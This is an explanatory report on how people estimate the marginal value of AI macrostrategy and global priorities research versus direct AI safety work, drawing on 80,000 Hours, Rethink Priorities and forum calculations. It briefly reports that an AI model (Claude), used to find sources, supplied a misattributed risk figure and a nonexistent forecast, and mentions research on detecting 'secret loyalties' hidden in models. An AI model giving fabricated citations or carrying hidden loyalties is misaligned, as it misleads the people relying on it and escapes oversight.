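# Estimates of the value of extra AI macrostrategy and global priorities research

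## What is being estimated

AI macrostrategy research is the study of the largest questions about advanced AI: which problems matter most, how events may unfold, and what people should aim for. Global priorities research is the study of which of the world's problems most deserve money and effort, and of how to compare them. Both fields are small and closely tied to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Some members have tried to estimate how much good one more researcher or dollar would do in these fields, and whether it would do more in direct AI safety work, meaning work to reduce a known AI risk.

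### The two fields and their neighbours

*GPI's research agenda*, from the Global Priorities Institute, centers on how to do the most good with limited resources. *Global priorities research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, splits the field into foundational and applied research. Foundational researchers use philosophy and economics to study questions far from any particular decision. A typical example is Elliott Thornley's paper for the institute on "person-affecting" views, which hold that people have no duty to bring happy people into existence. Thornley argues that every version of these views has implausible implications. If he is right, human extinction would be a much greater loss than the deaths of those alive at the time, and preventing it deserves more money. Applied researchers start from such answers and ask, for example, whether climate change or pandemics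 pose the larger risk of extinction, and which risk is easier to reduce.

Macrostrategy is a newer label than global priorities research, and the two fields overlap a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* (Zershaaneh Qureshi, April 2026) describes people who sketch how critical periods might go, look for problems that nobody is working on, and argue about what a good outcome would be. One example of their work is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. Another, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, that this would force a series of hard-to-reverse decisions (on new weapons or the rights of digital minds, for example), and that people cannot leave all of these decisions to future AI systems.

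The daily work in direct AI safety varies considerably between jobs. In its review of technical safety careers, 80,000 Hours describes researchers who run experiments on existing models to find dangerous behaviour and ways to mitigate it, and others who prove theorems about properties a safe system should have. Other people do applied policy research. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* covers questions such as which tests a developer should have to run before releasing a model and how governments should control computing power.

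All of these kinds of researchers can work on the same risk. For example, Forethought published a report arguing that a small group could use AI to seize power. This is macrostrategy because it makes the case that a problem exists and deserves attention. A technical researcher who accepts the case might build methods for detecting "secret loyalties", which are hidden dispositions in a model to serve one person or faction. A policy researcher might draft rules that make such loyalties harder to install. The categories overlap, and according to Forethought's *Donate* page, a member of its staff now develops both policy proposals and technical agendas on the subject.

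In *A case for strategy research*, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson sort this kind of work by how directly it bears on action. Values research settles what to care about, strategy research how best to pursue a high-level goal, and tactics research how to carry out the resulting plan. They class how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI as a tactics question. Prioritization research, which here means macrostrategy and global priorities research together, roughly covers values and strategy. Some authors use the term more widely. In *Doing Prioritization Better*, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team (2025) also includes ranking projects within one cause, such as malaria nets against malaria vaccines. An estimate of the value of prioritization in that wider sense may have little to do with macrostrategy.

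### Marginal and counterfactual value

Suppose a field's ten researchers have done 100 units of good. The first found most of what mattered, worth 70 units. The second added 12, each later researcher added no more than the one before, and the tenth added half a unit. The average is 10 units per researcher. If this pattern continues, an eleventh would add at most half a unit, so a donor who used the average to estimate the value of hiring one would overestimate it by a factor of at least twenty.

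The eleventh person's contribution is the marginal value, which is the good that one more researcher or dollar does given those already in the field. Donors and jobseekers need to know the marginal value because nobody is deciding whether the whole field should exist. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the general rule that marginal value is lower than average value when each addition achieves less than the one before, which is the normal case.

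Appeals to a field's track record are easy to misread for this reason. Forethought tells potential donors that early work by Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano was crucial in starting much of today's effort against AI risk. That may well be true, but these people were among the first in the field, so their results are weak evidence of what the next hire would achieve. Forethought also argues that new ideas now have a readier audience because people in government and at AI companies are already interested. This argument is more useful for estimating the value of extra research because it applies to the next researcher.

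The average can mislead in the other direction too. Rozendal and colleagues expect the value of a line of research to follow an S-shaped curve. Early workers make slow progress because the questions are still tangled, then each success opens up several new questions, and later the big questions are either solved or have turned out to be intractable. If a field is still on the lower part of that curve, its tenth member may achieve more than its first. The three authors offer the curve as a model and do not fit it to data, so it cannot show where macrostrategy stands today. It does show that falling returns are an assumption which an estimate has to defend. (A common choice is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good.)

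An estimate must also be counterfactual, meaning that it must compare what happened with what would have happened without the work. If the second researcher would have made the first researcher's discovery three years later, then the first researcher's work brought it forward by three years. That could be worth nearly all of her 70 units if the important decisions fell within those years, and very little if they came a decade afterwards. The same issue arises with jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference* points out that in a competitive career someone almost as good would usually have taken the post, so the good a person does directly can differ greatly from the difference that person makes.

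When several organizations each report the good that would not have happened without them, the sum of their claims can exceed the good they did together. If a discovery needed both a philosopher and an economist, it would not have happened if either had been missing, so each can truthfully claim full counterfactual credit for it.

### From a finding to a better action

The Unjournal's *What is global-priorities-relevant research?* offers a candidate definition of the direct impact of research: the value of the information it gives people for making better decisions. On that view a brilliant paper that changes no decision has no direct impact. Four things have to be true before an extra researcher does any good by this route:

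1. The researcher makes a finding.
2. Someone acts on it (this is uptake).
3. The new action is better than the one it replaced.
4. The change would not have happened anyway.

Put as a formula, the expected value of the extra researcher is

chance of a finding × chance of uptake, given a finding × (value of the new action − value of the old one) × share of that gain that would not have come anyway.

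In an example with invented numbers, research has a 20% chance of producing an important finding, a large funder has a 25% chance of acting on that finding, the resulting improvement is worth $40 million to the funder, and half of that value remains after allowing for what would have happened anyway. The product is $1 million. Errors in the terms also multiply, so an estimator who is too generous by a factor of two on all four will report a figure sixteen times too high.

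Technical safety research has to get through the same four steps, since a safety method protects people only if an AI company adopts it, but the odds at each step differ. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Macrostrategy research* that macrostrategy researchers will probably be less involved in policy circles than AI governance researchers, and will have less say over the technology than safety researchers inside a major AI company. Forethought writes mostly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government rather than directly for policymakers, so its findings usually have to reach decision-makers through someone else. But the audience for macrostrategy also includes grantmakers and nonprofit founders, who can change course without passing a law.

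The comparison with the replaced action is easy to forget, and omitting it badly inflates an estimate. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to handing out bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. The charity's impact is the good done by all $1.4 million, minus the good that Gates would otherwise have done with its $400,000. The same reasoning applies to research that redirects money. If a study moves $10 million to a programme that does 20% more good per dollar, the gain is equivalent to an extra $2 million for the old programme. An organization will find it easiest to report the full $10 million as "money moved", which overstates the gain.

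The difference can also be negative. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of imminent global famine, and 80,000 Hours cites it as speculative research that governments took too seriously. Many Indian states came to require sterilisation of people who wanted water, electricity or ration cards, and China introduced its one-child policy. The fears were badly exaggerated, and the measures were often very harmful. Evidence that decision-makers used a piece of research therefore does not show that the research did any good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a similar problem in its guide to applied policy research, where even after a law passes, it is usually hard to tell whether a given study made the difference or whether the law was a good one.

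The chain, read narrowly, may leave out most of the value. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, agrees that research matters through the decisions it improves, but he thinks written answers are only one of the assets that improve them. Others are competent advisers whom powerful people trust, a larger pool of trained researchers, and a shared sense of the risks. He puts perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research in assets other than the written product. He argues that nobody can draft a workable plan for the international control of AI many years ahead, but that people who have tried will be better prepared when one is needed. The 80% is one expert's guess about a neighbouring field, but if something similar holds for macrostrategy, an estimate that counts only papers and the decisions traceable to them could be too low by a factor of five. Technical safety research also trains people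 and builds credibility, so some caution is due before correcting only the macrostrategy side of a comparison between the two.

### Units that do not convert easily

The estimates use at least four units. Some give the most money that a funder should pay for a project or to keep a researcher. Others give a reduction in the risk of human extinction. For example, 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that better prioritization across governments, nonprofits and international organizations could lower that risk by between 1% and 10%. Estimates that grew out of global health use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost. Some authors use a number of people, so a finding might be worth the labour of a given number of additional researchers.

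Converting between health and extinction risk requires a moral judgement. As the Rethink Priorities team put it, someone has to decide how many lives saved today are equivalent to a 0.01% cut in extinction risk, and small changes in moral assumptions can reverse a ranking. For example, with a population of eight billion, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points (one chance in ten thousand) saves 800,000 lives in expectation if only people now alive count. If future generations also count, and we assume extinction would end or prevent a trillion lives in all, the same cut saves 100 million. The two figures differ only because of who is counted, which is the sort of question that Thornley's paper addresses.

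Estimates in the same unit can still mean different things. A "1% reduction" in extinction risk may mean one percentage point or one hundredth of the existing risk, which differ tenfold if the existing risk is 10%. A dollar figure depends on what else the funder could buy. A funder with plenty of money and few good projects should be willing to pay a great deal for a researcher, and less when money runs short, even though the researcher does the same work. Expressing value as a number of extra researchers avoids both problems, but requires deciding which researcher is the standard one and whether the extra people could be found at all.

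### Kinds of evidence

People have estimated this value in very different ways. Some start with the size of a problem and estimate the share that one more unit of effort might solve. Others model a funder that makes better grants when research changes its mind. Organizations have put a price on their own staff in surveys, and raters have scored papers and grants against each other. There is also a good deal of plain written judgement from researchers and the organizations that employ or advise them. Records of past influence provide evidence about uptake, as do counts of staff and money about how far returns have already fallen.

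Very little of this explicitly compares prioritization research with direct AI safety work. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* is one essay that does. It argues for models that combine forecasts about AI into guidance for action. Its author is "probably" more excited about the marginal person doing that than doing technical safety work, and is more than 70% confident that macrostrategy should grow relative to other kinds of alignment work. Its main reason is that the best AI safety projects may do over a hundred times as much good as the median one, so finding them matters a lot. The essay does not estimate how much better the marginal macrostrategist is, or how likely that person is to find those projects and persuade others to switch to them.

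Rethink Priorities' team lists the marginal value of information from different kinds of prioritization as a subject for future research. Most of the available estimates cover only one kind of work. To compare that work with safety research, a reader needs a second estimate, for safety research, that uses the same unit and makes the same allowance for what would have happened anyway.

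## Estimates from the size of the problem

One way to value an extra researcher is to start from the whole problem and work down. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) created a framework for this, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula with three inputs: the good that would come from solving the problem completely, the share of it that people would solve if they doubled their effort, and the cost of the doubling. Then

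good done per extra dollar = value of solving the whole problem × share solved by a doubling ÷ cost of the doubling.

80,000 Hours calls these inputs scale, solvability and neglectedness. Suppose ending a disease would save a million lives, the world spends $50 million a year on it, and doubling that with another $50 million would solve 2% of the problem. The extra money would then save 20,000 lives, at $2,500 each.

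Using the formula requires no knowledge of particular projects. This makes it attractive for original research and political advocacy, where 80,000 Hours thinks ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard. But a single guess, the share of the problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it, has to account for every step between hiring a researcher and someone making a better decision.

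Solvability was a qualitative score until February 2017, when *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined it as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the spending on it. A commenter pointed out that this percentage can change even when the problem doesn't. If a drug will cost $1 billion to develop, doubling spending from $10 million covers 1% of the cost, while doubling it from $100 million covers 10%. The drug seems ten times more solvable in the second case, but the doubling also costs ten times as much. A dollar buys the same progress in both cases, so solvability means little without the current spending figure.

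Estimates also depend on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one (malaria better than global health, for instance), so someone with a favourite cause can improve its rating by defining it more narrowly.

### Why a doubling

A doubling is a sensible unit if each one does about as much good as the last. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this in 2014, in work for the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford group. His argument starts from the fact that nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much effort it will take to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down a concrete description of human values.

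The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models such a problem as having a threshold, D. Once total spending reaches D the problem is completely solved, and until then it is not solved at all. As a rough test of deep uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from X to ten times X should hold more than 30% of the probability. The simplest distribution that fits spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. If x is the least that the problem could plausibly cost and y the most, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

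ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Returns are logarithmic, so doubling z adds ln 2 ÷ ln(y/x) to that chance, whatever z was. One more dollar adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)), so a dollar is worth a tenth as much when z is ten times as large.

Suppose the cost of solving a problem plausibly lies between $1 million and $10 billion. That range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing the true cost, so each doubling of total spending within it adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Failure rules out the lower costs and makes the remaining ones more likely. If researchers have spent $10 million without success, the next $1 million has about a 1.4% chance of solving the problem. After $100 million without success, it has about a 0.2% chance.

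Cotton-Barratt presents this as a crude model. Real uncertainty is closer to a smooth distribution with a single peak than to a flat one, though in his example the two differ by little more than a factor of two over the central range. The model is less accurate when people know something definite about the problem, such as that a long stretch of routine work must come first, or that a slow method is sure to succeed eventually. It also assumes that a solution exists, so if there is only a one in ten chance of that, every figure should be divided by ten.

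The argument so far is about a single question, but a research field contains many. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of the whole series, Cotton-Barratt (2014) suggests from some examples and some theory that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation for fields as well. He adds that people will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so the main effect of extra work is to bring the solution forward. The three-part formula leaves this out, so an estimator who doesn't make a separate allowance for it will credit the extra researcher with the solution itself instead of the years gained.

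In the model, z is everything ever spent on the problem, but 80,000 Hours considers a doubling of annual spending. If a field has spent $10 million a year for ten years, doubling its total spending would cost $100 million, while doubling its budget for one year would cost $10 million.

### Figures for global priorities research

In its profile of global priorities research, 80,000 Hours supplies all three inputs. The first is the 1–10% cut in extinction risk mentioned earlier. The field spends perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year. Doubling that might bring about 1% of the full benefit. If the percentages of risk are percentage points, then

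low: 1 point × 1% ÷ $10 million = 0.001 points per $1 million

high: 10 points × 1% ÷ $5 million = 0.02 points per $1 million.

With eight billion people alive, even the low figure means that $1 million saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. The same profile estimates that $15.5 million of donations for malaria nets would save around 2,000 lives, at nearly $8,000 each. Research could be about 600 times as cost-effective as malaria nets if extinction is likely enough and cheap enough to prevent, but a result that large is a reason to check the inputs carefully.

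The framework's scoring table is ambiguous about whether 1–10% means percentage points or a share of the existing risk. Its example of a 10% reduction is eliminating the risk from both nuclear war and pandemics, which fits either reading. If the total risk is 10% and the reduction is relative, the results above are ten times too high.

It is also unclear how long the doubling has to last. If one year of doubled spending permanently secures 1% of the benefit, the calculation needs no change. If the field has to stay twice as large for ten years, the cost is ten times higher. Taking the less favourable reading on both questions gives 0.00001 to 0.0002 points per $1 million, a hundred times lower than before.

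The inputs are old as well. 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to work on cause prioritisation research* (2016) describes the profile as the product of a 2014 investigation. Its budget table totals $5–6 million for 2015: $2.5 million at Open Philanthropy, $1–2 million at the Copenhagen Consensus Center (which commissions economists to rank projects), $800,000 for the relevant part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and under $1 million at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The upper figure of $10 million is a ceiling for 2018. 80,000 Hours updated the page as late as June 2023, according to the archived copy, *Research into global priorities*. The page describes the total as "definitely higher today" but gives no newer figure. If spending had risen to $50 million and nothing else had changed, the range would be 0.0002 to 0.002 points per $1 million.

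Much of that budget went to comparing causes such as foreign aid and health, so the estimate applies to AI macrostrategy only by analogy. Questions about AI might be easier or harder to answer, and different people need to hear the answers.

The 1% is the weakest of the three inputs. 80,000 Hours calls it a guess and adds that solvability varies a lot between questions, with applied and empirical ones often easier. In Cotton-Barratt's example with a range of four orders of magnitude, a doubling was worth 7.5%. To get down to 1% by widening the range alone, the difficulty would have to be uncertain over thirty orders of magnitude, which is absurd. A more natural interpretation is that the problem has roughly a 13% chance of being solvable within the original range. For prioritization, "solvable" has to include governments and foundations acting on the answers, so the 1% is partly a forecast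 of whether they will act.

In the 2014 investigation *Cause prioritization research*, Grace writes that better recommendations might improve the impact of 0.1% of philanthropic spending by 5% for ten years. Philanthropists spend over $300 billion a year, so the gain would be equivalent to $150 million of extra giving. If the research cost $5 million, the return would be thirty to one. Grace says only that the figures do not seem implausible. The calculation assumes that the research succeeds and that the funders would not have improved anyway, but a one in thirty chance of both would be enough to break even.

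Grace interviewed eight people in or near the field. Many of them, like her, had ties to effective altruism, and she tells readers to discount their agreement for that reason. Three said that much of the value in the short to medium term would come from learning how to do this kind of research. If so, early funding paid for methods as well as answers, and counting only redirected donations would leave out the value of those methods. Grace also concedes that the small number of funders is some evidence against the work, since many people might have been motivated to fund it.

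Neither of 80,000 Hours' two profiles of the field gives it a single numerical score. The earlier one calls the field "somewhat tractable and very uncrowded", and the newer one gives ranges. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, an older comparison of causes, gives numbered ratings, with a warning that they "do not correspond to any scale". Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that each area had a final score by 2016. Risks from AI scored highest, and prioritization research was in the same "recommended" group, but the entry does not give the score for prioritization research.

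The public scoring rules allow a rough estimate of the score. Every two points represent a factor of ten. A 1–10% reduction in extinction risk scores 14 to 16 for scale, spending of $10 million scores 8 for neglectedness, and 1% per doubling scores 4 for solvability. The total is 26 to 28.

### Figures for direct AI safety work

80,000 Hours applied the same method to AI. In a 2017 profile, Robert Wiblin put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at 1–10% and annual funding at $10 million. He estimated that doubling the funding would remove about 1% of the existing risk, which is a reduction of 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points per $1 million. His scores (15, 8 and 4) add up to 27.

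The two fields had almost the same inputs, and the AI score falls in the middle of the range for prioritization. 80,000 Hours treats any gap of three points or less as a close call, so its method could not rank one field above the other using its figures from that period.

Wiblin's field also included strategy research, such as when to expect particular AI capabilities and how to avoid an arms race, so the AI side of the comparison covered some of what is now called macrostrategy. Wiblin thought a single strategy paper could be a huge contribution because so little of this research existed, but also that strategists could easily do more harm than good, for example by advertising the advantages of winning a race.

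80,000 Hours later revised two of the inputs. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* puts the existential risk from AI at around 10% over a century, and spending on reducing it at around $50 million in 2020. If doubling that spending still removes 1% of the risk, an extra $1 million reduces the risk by 0.002 percentage points. This is close to the earlier estimate because the higher risk nearly offsets the larger budget.

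A more detailed calculation appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to know whether to go into AI safety or to get rich and donate. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, valued a new graduate's research career by the donations to GiveWell's recommended health charities that would do as much good. The career lasts only until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, on the reasoning that by then the matter will be settled one way or the other. The inputs were meant to be cautious:

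| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Wrongly attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Relative cut in risk per doubling of all research to date | 5% | A forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10% |
| Career before AGI | 3.6 years | A forecast of AGI around 2033 |
| Output over the career | 1.7 researcher-years | Norwegian data on how unevenly academics publish |
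| Output of the whole field | About 15,000 researcher-years | A field of about 1,100 people |
| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | Judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Births in future generations, discounted for other causes of extinction |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000–5,500 |

Hazem estimates the career's total value at $13.6 million. He discounts donations too, because a child saved from malaria may soon die in an AI catastrophe, or would have survived anyway in a world where AI ends poverty. On average, a donated dollar keeps 74% of its value. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million of donations over 3.6 years, or $5.1 million a year.

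In May a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's published estimate of the risk was 25%, and that the January 2026 AGI forecast cited in the post did not exist. Hazem had used Anthropic's Claude to find sources, could not say where the 0.75% had come from, and added a notice that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Replacing the 0.75% with 25% and changing nothing else would raise the post's answer to about $170 million a year.

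The stated inputs also don't reproduce the published total of $13.6 million. Multiplying them, with logarithmic returns, gives about 1,700 lives, worth $6.7 million, or about half the total. A 10% cut in risk per doubling would close the gap, but the post states 5%, and Hazem mentions 7% in a reply to a comment.

Some of the choices affect the estimate much more than a factor-of-two error would. Counting only the eight billion people now alive lowers it from $5.1 million a year to about $450,000. Hazem considers the cut in risk per doubling the least certain input and says nobody has measured it.

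Commenters raised the more basic objection that safety research may do harm. Michael Dickens thinks much of it already has, by making AI easier to commercialize and so speeding up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the whole difficulty is getting the sign of the effect right, and that even worthless research is harmful because it takes up attention. Hazem suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that a doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by the same amount. This lowers the expected value by only a fifth. With even odds, the expected value would be zero, so the size of the correction depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks harm is.

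A shorter calculation, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a much larger number. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* measures the benefit in years of life. In its median case, extinction ten years from now would destroy about 500 billion years of life, and the field has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, so the expected saving is 12.5 billion years. Divided among 2,500 researchers working for five years, that is a million years of life per researcher per year, which the post equates with donating £62.5 million annually. The pessimistic case assumes that extinction is 30 years away and that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years for a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%. Each researcher then saves about 40 years of life per year, or roughly one person, which is 25,000 times less than in the median case.

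The post calculates the value per researcher by dividing the field's total achievement by its headcount, which gives an average. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value is lower. If useful work began with ten people and each doubling since then has contributed equally, the marginal researcher out of 2,500 adds about 18% of the average, which lowers the estimate from £62.5 million to about £11 million. The post also multiplies every year of life at stake by 5%, which treats the reduction in risk as five percentage points. If the author meant 5% of a 10% risk, the estimate would be another ten times smaller.

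### The two fields in one unit

Comparing these estimates requires a price for a year of a researcher's time. 80,000 Hours' scoring table treats $10 million and 100 full-time staff as equivalent, which implies $100,000 per person. If a researcher costs twice that, the figures below for individual researchers should be halved.

| Estimate | Work | Cut in extinction risk per $1 million (percentage points) | Discount for replaceability |
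|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, inputs from 2015–18 | Global priorities research | 0.001 to 0.02 | None |
| Wiblin, 2017 | AI safety, including strategy | 0.001 to 0.01 | None |
| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 2020 spending | Reducing AI risk | 0.002 | None |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median case | Average AI safety researcher | 0.002 | None |
| The same post, pessimistic case | Average AI safety researcher | 0.0000005 | None |
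| Hazem, with 0.75% risk | New AI safety researcher | 0.000005 | 70% |
| Hazem, with 25% risk | New AI safety researcher | 0.0002 | 70% |

Differences in method account for most of the 200- to 4,000-fold advantage that global priorities research appears to have over direct safety work when the top row is compared with Hazem's original calculation. Hazem discounts for inexperience and replaceability and measures the newcomer against everything the field has produced, whereas 80,000 Hours makes neither discount explicitly and compares new money with a single year's budget. With a 25% risk, a researcher of average productivity and no discount for replaceability, Hazem's method gives 0.0012 points per $1 million, at the bottom of the range for global priorities research.

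The two calculations also assume different levels of total risk. Hazem's original inputs are a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2% risk of extinction from other causes in each generation, which together come to about 8.5% over a century. Under those inputs, even perfect prioritization could not lower extinction risk by ten percentage points. A fair comparison has to use the same total risk for both fields, and doubling that total doubles the value of both kinds of work. The chance of catastrophe therefore greatly affects whether either field beats malaria nets, but has almost no effect on which field beats the other, at least where both are working on the same risks.

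The last quantity to estimate is the share of the risk that each field removes per dollar, based on doubling one year's effort in each. Direct safety work, with about 1,100 people at $100,000 each, costs $110 million a year. If doubling that effort removes 5% of the risk, as Hazem assumes, each $1 million removes 0.045% of the risk. If it removes 1%, as Wiblin assumed, each $1 million removes 0.009%. For prioritization, the old budget is $10 million, and the guess is that doubling it brings 1% of the full benefit. If the full benefit equals a tenth of the risk, each $1 million removes 0.01% of the risk.

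Direct work comes out ahead of prioritization by a factor of four or five on Hazem's assumption and very slightly behind on Wiblin's. If the total risk is 10% and perfect prioritization could remove all of it, prioritization comes out ahead in both cases. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the risk a doubling removes in each field, which nobody has measured.

Spending matters just as much in the formula, but people can count it. 80,000 Hours' current guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, about ten times Wiblin's figure for 2017. That growth by itself makes an extra safety researcher worth about a tenth as much as before. Whether prioritization has become more valuable relative to direct work also depends on how fast prioritization has grown, and the $10 million used above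 is certainly out of date.

The two shares are also not independent. Global priorities research lowers extinction risk mostly by moving money and people into work that reduces it, and direct AI safety is one of the main places they might go. Someone who thinks safety research hardly works should also expect less from a study that sends more people into it. For that person, most of the value of prioritization would have to come from studies that find something better for those people to do.

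In June 2025, 80,000 Hours removed global priorities research from its list of pressing problems, along with other "meta" work such as building effective altruism. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that such work had always been difficult to rank against the problems it is meant to help solve. 80,000 Hours still considers the work very important and now covers it among its career reviews.

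## Models of research that changes a funder's decisions

The estimates in the previous section rely on a single guess about what a doubling of effort would solve, and that guess has to include whether anyone acts on the research. Another approach is to follow one research project to one funder and estimate how much it improves the funder's grants. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* (2023) does this for research on global health and animal welfare. The organization does commissioned research for funders, so it was estimating the value of its own work. But it published the inputs and formulas, and anyone who disagrees can change them.

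### From a report to healthy years of life

In its first global health example, a funder gives $1 million a year to programmes that cost about $20,000 per DALY averted. All of this money is open to influence, and researchers want to move it to programmes that cost $250 per DALY averted.

They first have to find such a funder. Rethink Priorities doesn't list a chance for this step in the example, but its totals imply 95%. The report then has a 90% chance of reaching a conclusion worth acting on, and the funder has a 30% chance of acting on it. Multiplying the three gives about a 26% chance of uptake, so the project moves $256,500 in expectation.

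With that money, the old programmes would avert 13 DALYs and the new ones 1,026. The researchers allow a 1% chance that they have ranked the two sets of programmes the wrong way round, which leaves a gain of about 1,004 DALYs a year. They multiply this by the years of counterfactual credit, which is how much earlier the funder changed course because of the research, and here they claim one year.

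The last input is the cost of the project. The research takes 2.5 staff eight weeks, and finding the funder takes a quarter of a person-year. At $181,000 per person-year, including overheads, the research costs about $70,000 and the search about $45,000, or $115,000 in all.

Rethink Priorities gives a cost of $88,000 in its first example and $115,000 in its second, although the staffing inputs are identical. The lower figure results if the search takes a tenth of a year instead of a quarter. The table shows how much this matters.

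| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per DALY, old programme | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per DALY, new programme | $250 | $100 |
| DALYs gained by the research | 1,004 | 2,262 |
| Published project cost | $88,000 | $115,000 |
| Published research cost per DALY | $89 | $50 |
| Research cost per DALY if both projects cost $115,000 | $114 | $51 |
| Research cost per DALY if both projects cost $88,000 | $88 | $39 |

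Rethink Priorities uses these examples to argue that research can sometimes match or beat very good direct giving, even if it brings the funder's decision forward by only a year. Its benchmark is $50 to $100 per DALY, GiveWell's estimate for the health charities it recommends. The first example falls within that range at $89 but not at $114. The second still meets the benchmark after the correction.

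The chance of a mistake about direction also affects the examples differently. In the first, a 1% chance of error removes only about 1% of the gain. In the second, it removes 2%, because a mistaken funder loses the improvement and also suffers an equal loss. The difference is trivial here, but it would be large if the researchers had a one in four chance of being wrong.

### When research beats giving the money away

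Let p be the chance of uptake, M the money moved per year and T the years of credit. Let e0 and e1 be the good done per dollar before and after the change, and C the cost of the research. The research does pMT(e1 − e0) of good in expectation. A donor who gave C directly to the better option would do C × e1 of good. Dividing both by e1 shows that research wins when

pMT(1 − e0/e1) > C.

The left side is the most a donor should pay for the research, in dollars that could otherwise go to the better grants. If the new grants are 10% better than the old ones, 9% of the money moved counts toward this maximum. If they are twice as good, half of it counts, and if they are ten times as good, 90% does. The share can exceed 100% only if the old grants were doing harm, because stopping them is then also a benefit.

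By this rule the research in the first example is worth $251,000, and in the second $226,000. Both are about twice the $115,000 cost.

But the rule compares research with giving to the option the funder ends up choosing, and a donor may know of something better. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the organisation's target as at least one year of healthy life for roughly every $50 spent. At that price, 1,004 DALYs cost about $50,000 and 2,262 cost about $113,000. A donor with access to such grants should turn down the first research project. The second falls just short of breaking even.

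Rowe (2025) gives an example of why this matters in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*. An adviser can move $1 million from a charity producing 95 units of good per dollar to one producing 105, or persuade an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from something useless to something producing 10. Both moves produce 10 million extra units. But if each gain is divided by the good per dollar of wherever the money ends up, the rule values the first move at about $95,000 and the second at $1 million. Dividing both gains by the good per dollar of the donor's own best option avoids this. If that option is the 105-unit charity, both moves are worth about $95,000.

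Rowe concludes that people who care about impact pay too little attention to funders whose current grants do very little good. There are many more of them, and they have more room to improve. An experienced fundraiser replied that most philanthropists give for personal or institutional reasons that are hard to influence, and that attempts to win over new donors fail far more often than they succeed. Under the rule, both e0 and p are lower for these funders.

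Funders themselves use this kind of comparison. GiveWell modelled what its $3.8 million contribution to a study involving eyeglasses would achieve if spent elsewhere. It considered alternatives 8, 10 and 12 times as good as cash transfers, weighted them by likelihood, and discounted future benefits at 4% a year. The weighted average is 10.4 times, so the study had to do better than an already very good grant.

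The rule has another assumption built into it, which is that the donor already knows about the better option. This is reasonable if specialists agree on what is best and the research only has to persuade a funder. It is less reasonable if the research discovers the option, because the donor could not have given to something nobody had thought of. The money would then have gone to grants like the old ones, and the test becomes

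pMT(e1/e0 − 1) > C.

This test is easier to pass. For a funder that spends $1 billion, a 1% chance of finding grants that are 10% better is worth as much as an extra $1 million for the old grants. Research that uncovers a new problem is closer to this case than research that ranks known charities is, so the stricter rule may undervalue some macrostrategy research.

### Years of counterfactual credit

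Rethink Priorities defines T as the time the funder would otherwise have taken to make the same change, perhaps after commissioning a similar report from someone else. T is very hard to estimate, and could be less than half a year or more than five years. Because doubling T doubles the value of the research, the estimate can determine whether a project counts as worthwhile.

Rethink Priorities warns against taking even a funder's direct statement about a report's influence literally, since people don't know what they would have done without the report. There is also no standard figure for how much research influences each funder, because a funder who would have reached most of a team's conclusions on their own within a year or two might never have thought of one of the others.

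For this reason Rethink Priorities suggests that the years of credit may follow a log-normal distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones. If half of all projects bring a decision forward by less than a year, but one in twenty brings it forward by more than ten, the average is about 2.7 years. An estimate that used the median of one year would therefore undervalue the research programme by a factor of 2.7. However, the long delays deserve some scepticism because nobody can observe them.

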